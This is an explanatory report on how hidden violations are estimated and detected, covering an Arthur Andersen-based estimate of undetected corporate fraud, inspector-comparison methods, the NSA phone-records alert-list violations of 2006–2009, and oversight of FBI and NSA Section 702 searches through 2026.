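Calvin's method still needs somebody to discover the accounting error eventually. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) tries to estimate how many frauds nobody discovers. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US accounting firms, after the fraud at its client Enron became public in late 2001.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies that year, and all of them had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully, as did journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls). The researchers counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies.

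Let f be the share of companies that had committed fraud. Let d be the share of frauds that come to light under ordinary scrutiny, and s the share that came to light under the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients. If fraud was equally common in both groups:

Fraud found at other companies / fraud found at Andersen's clients = (f × d) / (f × s) = d / s

The unknown f cancels out. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, s is 1 and the ratio is d. For example, if 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed fraud, ordinary scrutiny would find one fraud in three.

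The researchers repeated the calculation for four kinds of misconduct.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases found | Estimated share that ordinary scrutiny detects |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct pursued by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

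The best estimate is that 33% of fraud is detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines only the first two kinds, because a new auditor is much more likely to notice false accounts than, say, a secret price-fixing agreement with a competitor. In an average year, 3.4% of large public companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, detected or not.

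"Fraud" is a loose term here. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court found that anyone intended to deceive, and Dyck and colleagues say corrected accounts do not measure fraud. The second row is therefore the most relevant to organizations worried about unintended violations.

#### Were Andersen's clients different?

The 33% would be too low if Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other companies, because the extra cases would then reflect their conduct rather than better detection. Dyck and colleagues found no more detected misconduct among Andersen's clients than among other companies from 1998 to 2000. This is weak evidence by itself, since a lax auditor's clients could commit many frauds that go undetected. A better test uses scores that estimate the risk of manipulation from a company's published figures, and Andersen's clients didn't score worse on these either.

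The groups also differed by industry, with Andersen having more clients in utilities and communications and fewer in banking. The researchers repeated the calculation with individual industries left out and describe the results as substantially unchanged. That is fair for corrected accounts, where the estimates stay between 31% and 37%. But there are only 21 cases of fraud exposed by auditors, so a few companies can change that estimate a lot, and leaving out communications and transport raises it from 29% to 59%.

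#### Did the extra scrutiny find everything?

The extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients almost certainly didn't expose every fraud. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that in about a quarter of cases, the partner who had run the audit at Andersen moved to the new firm with the client. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the share detected in normal times would fall from 33% to about 27%. Other companies also attracted more suspicion than usual after Enron, so 33% is too high for normal times for that reason too. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit.

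The estimate of how much ordinary auditors miss could instead be too high. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that a reasonable colleague would have accepted, in which case some of the extra corrections would reflect stricter judgments rather than hidden violations.

#### Late or never?

Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference in fraud discoveries between Andersen's former clients and the comparison group from 2004 to 2006, which suggests that many of the frauds exposed by the extra scrutiny would otherwise have stayed hidden. If those frauds would have come to light a year or two later anyway, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer discoveries in that period. The numbers are small for two of the three available measures, however, so the researchers could have missed a modest drop.

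The estimate, which covers frauds that came to light within a 25-month window, also suggests a rough detection delay. If ordinary scrutiny exposes a third of existing frauds in 25 months and continues at the same monthly rate, it needs about three and a half years to expose half of them. The confidence interval gives a range of roughly two and a half to five years. ACFE's median for financial statement fraud, which counts only detected cases, is two years. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different companies and periods, but one would expect a longer delay once undetected cases are included.

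### Detection-controlled estimation

Organizations can learn about undetected violations by comparing inspectors, since some find more than others. This gives them similar information to an auditor's collapse without having to wait for one. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed this idea into a method called detection-controlled estimation and applied it to safety inspections of US nuclear power plants.

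The method uses two equations. One gives the chance V that a site is in violation, which may depend on things like its age or its managers. The other gives the chance D that the inspector finds a violation that is there, which may depend on the inspector's experience or workload. The inspection records show only the combined result:

Chance of a recorded violation = V × D

Chance of a clean report = (1 − V) + V × (1 − D)

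The second line matters most because a clean report can mean either that the site was clean or that the inspector missed a violation. Treating every clean report as a clean site will therefore underestimate violations. The researcher instead chooses the versions of both equations that make the whole set of findings and clean reports most likely.

Suppose a company assigns two inspectors to similar sites at random. Ms. Adams reports violations at 30% of her sites and Mr. Brown at 15% of his. The sites are equally likely to be in violation, so Brown must be half as likely as Adams to report a violation when there is one.

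This doesn't show how good either inspector is. If Adams finds everything, 30% of sites are in violation and Brown finds half of the violations. If Adams finds 60%, half of all sites are in violation and Brown finds only 30% of the violations. The records alone show only that at least 30% of sites are in violation and that Brown misses at least half of them. To get an exact figure, researchers need a further assumption. Dyck and colleagues assume that the extra scrutiny after Enron, their equivalent of Adams, finds everything. Researchers who use two-equation models usually assume a particular mathematical form for V and D.

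These assumptions can greatly affect the estimates. Dyck and colleagues compare their results with several models of this general type. One, by Wang and colleagues, implies that 10% to 15% of companies newly listed on the stock market committed fraud. Another, by Zakolyukina, implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. The models cover different conduct, which explains some of the gap, but a detection share of 6% would lead to a very different view of how well auditing works than a share of 33%.

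The way inspectors are assigned also affects how many violations they find. If the company sends Adams to its most troubled sites, she will find more violations even if she is no better than Brown at detecting them. She will find fewer if staff know that she is strict and clean up before she arrives. The Andersen study avoids the second problem because it counts only frauds that began before anyone could have expected the extra scrutiny.

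An internal audit unit could estimate how many violations its inspectors miss by sending two of them to the same 100 sites without letting them compare notes. Suppose Adams finds violations at 30 sites, Brown at 15, and both at 10. Brown found 10 of Adams's 30, so he seems to find about a third of violations. His 15 would then be a third of the total, which gives 45 sites in violation. The two inspectors found 35 between them, so they probably missed about 10.

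This calculation assumes that Brown is no more likely to find the violations Adams found than the ones Adams missed. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number missed is probably higher than 10. If both have learned the same wrong version of the rule, they will miss the same violations, and the estimate will not include them.

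## When the audit tests a wrong description: NSA phone records, 2006–2009

For more than two and a half years, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, broke a court's rule every day while its own lawyers, inspectors and compliance staff reviewed its phone records program. They all relied on the same wrong description of one automated process, and none of them checked it against what the software did.

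### The rule

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Each record showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA could keep the records for five years but could search them only with numbers for which it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to certain terrorist organizations. This meant somebody had to be able to state facts that would lead a sensible person to suspect the link.

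Seven NSA officials could decide that a number met this standard, and the agency's lawyers also had to review numbers used by Americans. An analyst could then use an approved number as the starting point for "contact chaining", in which software listed every number that had been in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then the contacts of those contacts. The court allowed no more than three steps.

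This restriction was a large part of why the court accepted the program. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March, Judge Reggie Walton explained that nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating, which would ordinarily be enough to refuse the request. The court had agreed because the government swore that the records were vital to national security and promised to limit access to them. Walton added that the court "must rely heavily on the government to monitor this program", so the government was auditing itself, subject to the court's review.

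### What the alert list did

The NSA built its "alert list" before the court's first order, to help analysts decide which new phone records to look at first. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), filed on 17 February with a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explains how it worked:

1. Counterterrorism staff put phone numbers that interested them on the list. Many were already targets of the NSA's other surveillance, which did not require the court's suspicion standard.
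2. As new phone records arrived each day, software compared them with the list. It looked for contact between a listed foreign number and any US number, or between a listed US number and any foreign one.
3. When it found a match, the software alerted a supervisor.
4. If the listed number was approved, the software automatically chained its contacts through the stored phone records. If not, it left the stored records alone, and the supervisor considered whether the number met the standard.

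The violation happened in step 2, because the software was already searching the court-restricted records with unapproved numbers. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11%, were approved.

The NSA had described the process quite differently to the court. In its first report, filed on 18 August 2006, it said that staff evaluated each foreign number and added only those that met the standard to the list. The agency repeated this description in every later report, including the one it filed in December 2008.

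The NSA even reported the wrong size for the alert list, because it took its figures from a different list. That list, the "station table", recorded past decisions about which phone numbers met the standard. The December 2008 report put the alert list at 27,090 numbers as of 2 November, but about ten weeks later the alert list had 17,835. Counting its entries would probably have led someone to ask questions.

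### How the wrong description reached the court

The trouble started with the wording of the court's restriction, which covered access to "the archived data". At the NSA, this normally meant records stored in the databases that analysts search, not records still being processed on their way in. The staff who designed the alert list therefore believed they could compare incoming records with any phone number.

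On 25 May 2006, the day after the court's first order, counterterrorism staff sent draft procedures to the NSA's lawyers, and a lawyer approved them about four hours later. The procedures called for a supervisor to check whether a number met the standard after it had set off an alert, which makes sense only if the alert list could contain unapproved numbers. The lawyer consulted a colleague and added a reminder that staff could search the archived data only with numbers that met the standard. She clearly cared about the rule, but she applied it only to the stored records and let staff compare incoming records with the list.

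A different NSA lawyer drafted the first report to the court that August. He misunderstood how the alert list worked (his exact belief is redacted in the declassified declaration). But he asked other lawyers and the operational staff to check the draft and make sure everything in it was "absolutely true".

The main operational reviewer knew that the list had an approved part and an unapproved part. The draft left out the unapproved part, but the reviewer still thought the draft was legally correct, because the software chained contacts through the stored records only from approved numbers and the lawyers had already approved the procedures. So the lawyer was relying on operational staff to correct his facts, but the reviewer trusted the lawyers to know which facts mattered. Alexander also told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

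At a hearing on 18 August 2006, the judge asked an NSA witness whether the report was true and accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge. The witness said it was, and nobody reviewed the description after that.

Some people inside the agency knew about this. Walton later asked for the name of everyone who had known that the list contained unapproved numbers. The NSA's answer included three program managers and two lawyers who knew, or may have known, from May 2006 and who were also on the distribution list for the reports to the court. They may not have read the reports, but for more than two years they apparently could have found the problem by comparing the reports with what they knew about the list.

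### What the reviewers examined

The program received plenty of attention in the meantime.

| Review | What the reviewers looked at |
|---|---|
| Joint report by the NSA's inspector general and general counsel, July 2006 | Whether the planned controls were adequate |
| Inspector general's study, September 2006 | The design of controls on collecting, searching and sharing the records |
| Monthly meetings of oversight and operational staff, May 2006 to January 2008 | How the NSA was carrying out several sensitive programs, including this one |
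| Twice-yearly reviews of the alert list by counterterrorism staff | Whether the listed numbers still belonged to the right groups of targets |
| At least eight oversight sessions attended by the Department of Justice before January 2009 | The phone-records program; the NSA found no sign that unapproved numbers on the list came up |
| Regular spot checks from August 2008 | Searches that analysts had run on the stored records |

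The inspector general's office came closest to preventing the violation. In April 2006, before the court's first order, it suggested spelling out the alert process in the order. The operational staff did not adopt the suggestion. If they had, the judge would have had to decide, before the process started, whether it was allowed.

Later that year, operational staff indicated to the inspector general in writing that the numbers on the alert list were approved, so the inspector general concentrated on searches of the stored records. At least one employee thought someone had also briefed the inspector general's office on how the process really worked, but Alexander did not vouch for this memory. The office based its study on interviews and documents, and warned that it had not done the testing needed to judge whether the controls worked in practice. It concluded that the controls were "adequate"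 and in several respects stricter than the court required.

One of the study's recommendations was to regularly compare the numbers that analysts had searched with the numbers that officials had approved. This test would have worked well on the alert list. An auditor who picked two numbers from the list at random in January 2009 and looked them up in the station table would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one that was unapproved.

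The inspector general relied on the operational staff's description of the alert list, and the list as described fully complied with the rules. More frequent reviews of this kind would also have missed the violation, since it belonged to the blind-spot share *b* in the earlier formula. The staff who reviewed the list twice a year saw the actual phone numbers, but they were checking them for something else.

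The court had ordered three NSA offices to review the program and required regular reports. But the reports repeated the wrong description, so a judge who read them closely would not have found the error either.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

On 9 January 2009, Department of Justice lawyers visited the NSA for a briefing on the phone records. They asked about the alert process, and someone from the operational side described it. The lawyers noticed that the description didn't match what the NSA had been telling the court. They wrote to the agency the same day to confirm that they had understood correctly. The NSA replied on 14 January, and the department notified the court the next day.

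The NSA tried to repair the process, but then found that it had loaded the wrong list of numbers. It shut the whole process down on 24 January.

| Date | Event | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2006 | First court order; the comparisons begin almost immediately (onset) | 0 |
| 18 August 2006 | The NSA files the wrong description | 86 |
| 9 January 2009 | The lawyers notice the discrepancy (recognition) | 961 |
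| 15 January 2009 | The Department of Justice notifies the court (disclosure) | 967 |
| 24 January 2009 | The NSA shuts down the alert process (correction) | 976 |
| 2 March 2009 | Walton restricts access to the records | 1,013 |

The detection lag was 961 days, or about 31 and a half months. The disclosure lag to the court was six days, and the escalation lag was at most six days too, because the court had the power to stop the practice. The judge's order came 46 days after the notice. The detection lag made up about 95% of the time from the first comparison to the order.

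The NSA (2009) informed the Senate's intelligence committee later, on 25 February, 47 days after the violation was recognized. The public found out only when the government declassified the documents in September 2013.

The six-day figure is impressively short, but it counts from the day somebody recognized the violation. Under EPA's prudent-person test, the count could start in May 2006, when an NSA lawyer read and approved the procedures, which would make the disclosure lag about 32 months. Whether the earlier date is fair depends on how reasonable the NSA's reading of "archived" was, and the judge was critical of that reading.

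### The government's account and the judge's reply

Walton first responded on 28 January with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Preliminary Notice of Compliance Incident Dated January 15, 2009* (2009). He wrote that he was "exceptionally concerned" about what looked like a "flagrant violation". He asked the government seven questions, including why none of the three offices that were supposed to review the program had found the problem. He also asked whether he should punish anyone for contempt of court.

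In its reply, the Department of Justice admitted that the court had not authorized the alert list as the NSA used it, and that the descriptions were wrong. But it argued that nobody had intended to break the rule or deceive the court. It said the operational staff had followed their lawyers' advice, and the lawyers had misunderstood both the order and the system. Criminal contempt requires a willful violation, and the department did not consider this one willful.

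The department also argued that the damage was limited. The NSA had reviewed all 275 reports that it had produced from the phone records and sent to other agencies since May 2006. It found none in which the chaining had started from an unapproved number. In one case the number was unapproved when it set off the alert, but a supervisor approved it before the chaining began. The review shows that the second safeguard mostly held, but not that the alerts were harmless, because they told NSA analysts about contacts they had no permission to look for. From January 2008 the alerts also showed the US numbers involved, which the software had previously hidden.

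The case for an honest mistake is fairly strong. People who want to hide a practice don't usually describe it in written procedures and send them to their lawyers, and the NSA's staff explained the process openly as soon as somebody asked the right question. But the account comes from an agency facing possible punishment, and much of it rests on what employees remembered more than two years later. Walton didn't rule on whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

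He did reject the explanation based on the word "archived", saying it "strains credulity". The NSA decides when and where to store the records it receives, so it could avoid a rule that applied only to archived records by searching records before archiving them. That would make compliance "merely optional".

Alexander had also said that the lawyers' approval was unsurprising, because the NSA could lawfully collect information on the unapproved numbers under its other powers. Walton replied that if this was so, the root of the problem was that the NSA had treated specially restricted phone records like any other intelligence it collected, not that it had misunderstood a word.

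He concluded that the NSA had violated the restrictions so often that this part of the program had "never functioned effectively". He let the agency go on collecting records because the government insisted they were vital. But it could no longer search them for intelligence without asking the court each time, except to deal with an imminent threat to someone's life. In those cases it had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

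### What the full review found

Alexander had meanwhile ordered an "end-to-end" review of the systems and working practices for handling the phone records. On 18 February 2009, the day after the government filed its explanation of the alert list, the reviewers found that a second automated tool had also been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The government reported it eight days later in the Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009). The tool had run for about 1,000 days, and the reviews that missed the alert list had missed it too. According to a summary of the notice on Lawfare, a national security law website, the government also reported that three analysts had searched the records with 14 unapproved numbers without realizing which records they were searching.

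Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had also unknowingly searched with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, and the court learned of it that October. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access to the phone records. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched with five unapproved numbers. Two others then made 280 improper searches between December 2008 and January 2009, even though the change was fully in place. Given this history, Walton refused to accept new software as evidence that the NSA had solved a problem, and he doubted that the discovery of 18 February would be the last.

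He was right. The government reported several more problems during the following months:

| Notice to the court | What the NSA had been doing |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2009 | Approving some US numbers without the required legal review |
| 8 May 2009 | Letting technical staff share certain numbers from the records with analysts who had no access to them |
| 15 June 2009 | Letting analysts search with an unapproved number if it was linked to an approved one |
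| 16 June 2009 | Giving analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center access to search results from which nobody had removed Americans' details |
| 26 June 2009 | Sharing information about Americans under the NSA's general rules instead of the court's stricter ones |
| 4 August 2009 | Using software with a feature that revealed information from a fourth step of chaining |

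The Department of Justice's *Preliminary Notice of Possible Compliance Incident* (2009), dated 8 May, concerned the numbers shared by technical staff. The numbers did not belong to specific users, and the court later authorized the practice, so this incident was much less serious than some others. The database open to other agencies was a bigger problem. About 250 outside analysts had permission to use it, and about 47 of them opened folders containing the unfiltered results.

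The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), prepared that August, summed up the review and identified no single cause. The NSA concluded that it had focused mainly on how analysts used the data, that the system was complex, and that the people responsible for it did not share an understanding of the whole system or of the court's orders. The department also conceded that the NSA had in several instances handled the records like information from its other collections, which is very close to what Walton had suspected in March.

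The same report describes the remedies. New software checked each number against the station table before a search and blocked those that were unapproved. The NSA also revoked the automated tools' access to the main database and required everyone with access to the records, including technical staff, to learn the court's restrictions. This training matters for cases like the alert list because the engineers who know what a program does can report a violation only if they also know the rule.

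A few months of tracing what the systems did with the records turned up more kinds of violation than almost three years of regular reviews. The judge's anger probably explains some of the difference, since the NSA had a much stronger reason to look hard in 2009 than in 2006. But the second automated tool suggests that the method mattered too. A reviewer who reads only the logs of analysts' searches won't find a tool that searches by itself, but one who checks which programs can open the database should find it fairly quickly.

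### The internet-metadata program

The NSA ran a similar bulk program for internet metadata, such as the addresses on emails. Because Walton knew the two programs were alike, he also ordered the government to check whether the NSA was following the internet program's rules, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread, Internet Dragnet Dump 3* (2014), a blogger's reconstruction from the declassified files.

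The check found a violation almost at once. In February, the Department of Justice told the court that one of the NSA's methods for approving email addresses broke the rules. The method allowed the NSA to temporarily approve a US-based account as a starting point for searches solely because it had been in direct contact with an account on the alert list. The NSA stopped using this method, and Alexander promised an end-to-end review of the internet program as well.

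That review missed a much larger violation, which concerned what the NSA collected rather than how it searched. The court had first authorized the program in July 2004, for certain categories of metadata only. Judge John Bates of the same court later found, in an opinion declassified in 2013, that the NSA had collected data outside those categories from the start and had continued for roughly five years. Almost every record contained some of this data, although the NSA's lawyers were supposed to be checking samples throughout that time.

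Bad luck in sampling can't explain this, because if nearly every record is in violation, the first one a lawyer opens almost certainly will be too. The lawyers must have either skipped the checks or looked at unauthorized data without recognizing it. The government did not give Bates a full explanation, but he concluded that those responsible for oversight at the NSA had failed to do it effectively.

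The NSA's spot checks in the phone program show that it could find forbidden data when it knew what to look for. In 2006 the agency discovered that some phone records included the credit card numbers of callers who had paid by card, and it asked the phone companies to remove the numbers. From then on, its staff checked samples for card numbers. In March 2008 they found one, in a part of the record that the companies' filters did not cover. Spot-checking the internet data should have been far easier, but only for someone who compared each part of the record with the court's list of permitted categories.

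## When reviewers check samples after the fact: searches of Section 702 data

The people who reviewed the NSA's phone-records program mostly read descriptions of the system. For Section 702 data, Justice Department lawyers reviewed samples of the actual searches, usually weeks or months after analysts ran them. They found a great many violations, but the FBI took years to fix the causes, and the lawyers could not sample searches that the FBI's software never logged.

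Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The collected data includes messages between those foreigners and Americans, and analysts may search it only under set conditions.

An FBI analyst searching the data must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and word the search narrowly. Searches for Americans, such as by name or phone number, must meet extra requirements. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which also oversaw the phone-records program, approves the rules every year.

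### From the search log to the court

FBI analysts must label each search to show whether it concerns an American, and the software logs it. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the FBI sends its logs every week to lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who cannot open the FBI's search systems themselves. These reviewers work outside the FBI but within the Justice Department, which includes the FBI and answers to the court.

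Until 2024, the lawyers checked searches for information about Americans during periodic reviews of each FBI office. A law passed in April 2024 required them to check every search labeled as concerning an American within 180 days of the search. They began reading searches the week after they were run.

The lawyers still only sample the other searches. A typical office review covers 60 to 90 days of searches. They planned to review the large offices in Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles every two years and the rest every three or four, though they have said staffing may change this. They send analysts questionnaires, interview them and their supervisors, and write a report for the office's leaders.

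A 90-day window every four years covers about 6% of an office's time. If an analyst there starts mislabeling searches the same way every week, the next review will be two years away on average. The lawyers also take samples from the whole FBI, which could catch the mistake sooner. But one sample in 2024 had only 498 searches from 52 offices and headquarters units, an average of fewer than ten from each.

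Mislabeling matters because the labels determine which searches the lawyers read in full. In the year after the new law, they sampled about 11,200 searches that analysts had labeled as not concerning Americans, and 66 of those searches did concern Americans. One analyst who relied on outdated guidance had run 37 of the 66. In an earlier case, an analyst deliberately used the wrong label to see the results without writing a justification.

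When the lawyers find a violation, they consult the FBI's lawyers and then notify the court in writing. The court's Rule 13(b) requires the government to disclose every violation it discovers. Congress receives a report twice a year. ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor* points out that the court has no independent way to verify compliance, and that its judges have repeatedly complained about late notices.

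### The NSA's prohibited searches

The NSA collects some Section 702 data "upstream", from the networks that carry internet traffic. Its rules prohibited analysts from searching this data using Americans' names or other identifiers. On 24 October 2016, two days before the court's deadline for approving that year's rules, the government told the court that analysts had been running such searches on a significant scale.

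The NSA's inspector general had already looked into some of these searches and found the problem "widespread" in every period examined, according to Lawfare. The court blacked out the numbers of analysts and improper searches in the published opinion, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. emptywheel claims that the problem went back to at least 2013, which would mean it went undetected for about three years or more.

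The court had held a hearing on 4 October at which the government did not mention the inspector general's review. At another hearing on 26 October, the court blamed this on an institutional "lack of candor" and called the searches a "very serious Fourth Amendment issue", as Techdirt's *Latest FISA Court Order Details Why NSA Didn't Get Any 702 Requests* recounts. (The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches.)

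An official quoted by emptywheel gave a milder explanation, saying that the government did not know the full scale of the problem at the first hearing and that the judge was frustrated to hear of it three weeks later. This may be true, and it would explain why the government could not give a complete account. But it does not explain why the government failed to mention a review that was already under way, and it would not be a valid excuse under EPA's disclosure rule.

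According to *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, the court extended its deadline twice, to January and then to April 2017, while the previous year's rules stayed in force. In April it approved new rules and a narrower form of upstream collection. On 28 April the NSA (2017) stated that when incidents occur, "we immediately report them to oversight bodies". The claim of immediate reporting is hard to reconcile with the court's opinion.

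In a notice to the court in January 2017, the government called human error the main cause but also blamed the software. Some NSA systems searched several collections at once and included the upstream data unless the analyst opted out, so an analyst could break the rule by forgetting to do so.

### The FBI's improper searches

For several years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, the Justice Department's lawyers found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016 they found a rising number of violations and attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules. Some analysts searched for long lists of people for one general reason, such as vetting them, without asking whether the facts justified a search for each person.

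In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as analysts applied them, violated the law and the Fourth Amendment. It also criticized the FBI for not requiring analysts to write down why they expected a search for an American to produce foreign intelligence, as the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center did. Without that record, a reviewer who asked about a search months later had to rely on the analyst's memory.

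emptywheel's *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020) recounts that the FBI waited for a higher court to review the decision. The surveillance court approved revised procedures in September 2019. Analysts now had to give a reason before reading the results, but they could pick one from a menu. They continued to run improper searches, including searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

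The donor search shows how office reviews can miss a large violation. In a year with three million searches, its 19,000 make up about 0.6%. By the sampling formula, a random sample of 470 searches from the whole FBI would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But an analyst can run 19,000 searches in one office on one day. Reviewers who visit a different office, or check a different three months, will miss all of them, however many searches they read.

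#### From search to finding

Neither the lawyers nor the court published the dates needed to calculate a detection lag for each search, but some intervals are known. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, set up in 2020, sampled searches made from April 2020 to March 2021 and wrote up the results in November 2022, between 19 and 31 months after the searches. Since the 2024 law, the Justice Department's lawyers have had at most six months to check the searches they must review.

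The public waits longer to learn of violations. In 2023, The Record reported on a newly released court opinion, signed in April 2022, that described roughly 300,000 improper searches from 2020 and early 2021. The government also took nine months to publish an opinion issued in December 2019.

### Error rates before and after the changes

In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed both its software and its rules:

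- From June and August 2021, its two main search systems left out Section 702 data unless the analyst chose to include it.
- From June 2021, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches.
- From late 2021, analysts had to write their own justification for searching for an American instead of picking one from a menu.
- From March 2022, searches for politicians, journalists and some other groups needed approval from senior officials or lawyers.

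The number of searches and the error rate both fell sharply. The error rates below come from the Justice Department's reviews and count only searches that failed the basic legal standard.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Share of reviewed searches that failed the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Not available |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Not available |
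| 2024 | 5,518 | Less than 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |

The 2021 total is unusually high because it includes large batches of searches from one investigation of foreign hackers. Even so, the court noted a "precipitous decline" in searches after the FBI changed the default setting, and saw no other apparent explanation. The new default also eliminated most of analysts' accidental searches of this data.

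The FBI's own auditors found that 82% of the searches in their first sample met the standard, and 96% in a second sample from July 2021 to March 2022. Justice Department staff said that the auditors had become better at applying the standard between the two audits, so some of the increase may reflect changes in the auditors' judgments rather than better searches by analysts. Slow reviews also delay evidence of improvement. When the FBI announced the 96% figure in a statement carried by HSToday, it pointed out that every earlier public report covered a period before the reforms.

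A small error rate could still mean many violations. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a briefing by the civil-liberties group CDT, estimated that the FBI ran more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022. The figures in the table imply about 3,700, but that total counts repeated searches for the same term only once, so the real number was probably higher. In 2023 the court called the improvement encouraging but warned that the lawyers had examined only a fraction of the searches and might have missed serious violations.

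The 2024 change in the law removed much of that uncertainty for searches labeled as concerning Americans. From April 2024 to April 2025, the lawyers checked 9,089 of these searches and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard, 37 contained typing errors and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.

### A filter that left no record

The FBI's main search system had a "participants filter". After running a search, an analyst could choose one person from a list of those who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read only that person's messages. Choosing an American had much the same effect as searching for one, but the software did not log it as a search, so it did not prompt the analyst for a lawyer's approval or a written justification.

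The Justice Department's lawyers could have checked every search in the logs without finding one of these, just as the factory auditors who took readings only in the daytime could have missed what happened at night.

The reviewers learned of the filter in about August 2024. They have noticed other faulty features while watching FBI staff use the system, which they sometimes do during office visits and training. The visits are useful beyond the samples they produce, because a lawyer who watches an analyst work can ask what a feature does.

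The lawyers promptly told the court about the filter and investigated. They concluded that using it did count as a search. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, which relays reporting by the magazine WIRED, places their report to the court in February 2025 and the FBI's shutdown of the filter in March. The correction came about seven months after the first notice. The FBI later rebuilt the filter to log each use and require the same approvals as any other search, then turned it back on.

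Nobody could scan for past violations, because the system had kept no record of them. The lawyers thought most of the filtered searches would have met the legal standard, since each narrowed a search an analyst had already run. But those that concerned Americans probably broke the rules on approval, justification and record-keeping.

The 98.6% compliance rate covers only logged searches, so the missing records affect it too. If, hypothetically, analysts had used the filter on Americans 1,000 times that year without approval, the rate would have been 89%. The true number of such uses may be much smaller or larger. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General warns that later court decisions could change which of the FBI's actions count as violations.

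### The 2026 ruling and the lapse of the law

On 17 March 2026 the court issued another ruling on search filters. The ruling was still secret in October, when two senators demanded its release. Outsiders know of it from press reports, which IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes. The court reportedly found that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person, and that analysts had used filters without the required approvals, justifications and records. It ordered the government to rebuild the filters but let the surveillance continue for another year. The Justice Department reportedly appealed.

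Eight days after the ruling, the government issued a fact sheet claiming 98.9% compliance for the FBI's searches for Americans. WIRED found no mention of the court's findings in that fact sheet or in six others from the same month. The government then missed the 13 September deadline to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the government of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. In the text on Homeland Security News Wire, he also points out that agencies could leave unlogged searches out of both the annual count and the audits. By his account, the problem affected the CIA and the NSA too. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain the ruling.

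Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on an extension. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, when the court's latest yearly approval expires. In late November, senators still disagreed about whether a renewal could pass that year, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Under a bill the House passed in April, the office of the Director of National Intelligence would make monthly checks of every FBI search for an American.

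The future of the existing checks is less certain. The 2024 law's requirement that the Justice Department check every search for an American was set to end by 20 April 2026. FBI Director Kash Patel has told Congress that the bureau now has a "continuous double audit" of its searches. But in 2025 the FBI's audit unit for national security had more than a dozen vacancies, with only three employees and three contractors, whose contract was due to end in 2026. The FBI had also eliminated the post of assistant director for internal auditing and moved the office into another division. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers keep checking every search for an American, partly because they are independent of the FBI.

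### Does the record show that internal review works?

The Justice Department's own lawyers discovered both the rise in improper FBI searches and the filter. They reported both to the court, and the FBI's error rate fell after the changes that followed. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that summarizes a report by the staff of a federal privacy board, gives this account. It cites 98.5% compliance and a fall in FBI searches for Americans from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. It also treats the filter as a problem the government has fixed, which the secret ruling may contradict.

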